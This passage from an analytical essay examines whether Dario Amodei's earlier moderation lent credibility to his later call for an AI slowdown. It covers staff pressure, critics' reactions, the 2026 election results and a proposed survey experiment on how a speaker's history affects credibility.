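The influence of pressure from staff and the flank is harder to judge. The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation both came before the September essay, and a company that is losing researchers over safety has a reason to show that it takes safety seriously. But Amodei's position had already hardened by June, and people on the flank had been asking for a slowdown since 2023 without persuading him. He still rejects their earlier reasoning. The pressure probably affected the essay's timing more than its content.

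The idea that past moderation builds up credibility for a later warning has the weakest support. Amodei's opponents had never credited him with moderation, so he had no such credibility with them. LeCun answered the September warnings by calling him deluded. After the November elections, Dossier's *The Midterms and AI's Credibility Problem* called him "the face of AI doomerism" and asked why companies keep building AI if the dangers are grave. In the terms of Eagly and her colleagues, such listeners could already attribute his warning to his temperament or his business, so they did not need to consider the facts.

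The elections don't settle the matter either. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports that a political committee backing candidates who favour AI regulation won all six races it spent money on, and that voters chose to restrict data centres in 44 of the 45 local ballots with complete counts. But it says it is unclear how much the risks of AI itself influenced votes, as opposed to noise, electricity bills and dislike of technology money. It also names Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, among the officials who favour stronger measures such as a pause.

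Moderation may have helped with an audience too small to show up in polls. An official who had read Amodei's arguments for limited rules might have taken the September essay seriously because Amodei no longer thought such rules were enough. But no official seems to have said so publicly, and the accord is too mild to be good evidence that anyone changed their mind.

Researchers could test the idea directly by showing participants the same passage from the September essay with different accounts of the speaker's past. Some would read about years of moderate statements, some about years of alarm, and some would read no history. Half of each group would first read about Hugging Face, making six groups in total. If the effects are as small as those in the research on radical flanks, each group would need about 800 people, which a national polling company could afford.

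Moderates who save their credibility by holding back their strongest warning until the evidence is overwhelming also leave legislators less time to act on it. Amodei wrote in June that governments' first moves on AI were at least a year behind the technology. When he did call for a slowdown, the House of Representatives was in recess until November, and the accord that followed 17 days later was voluntary.
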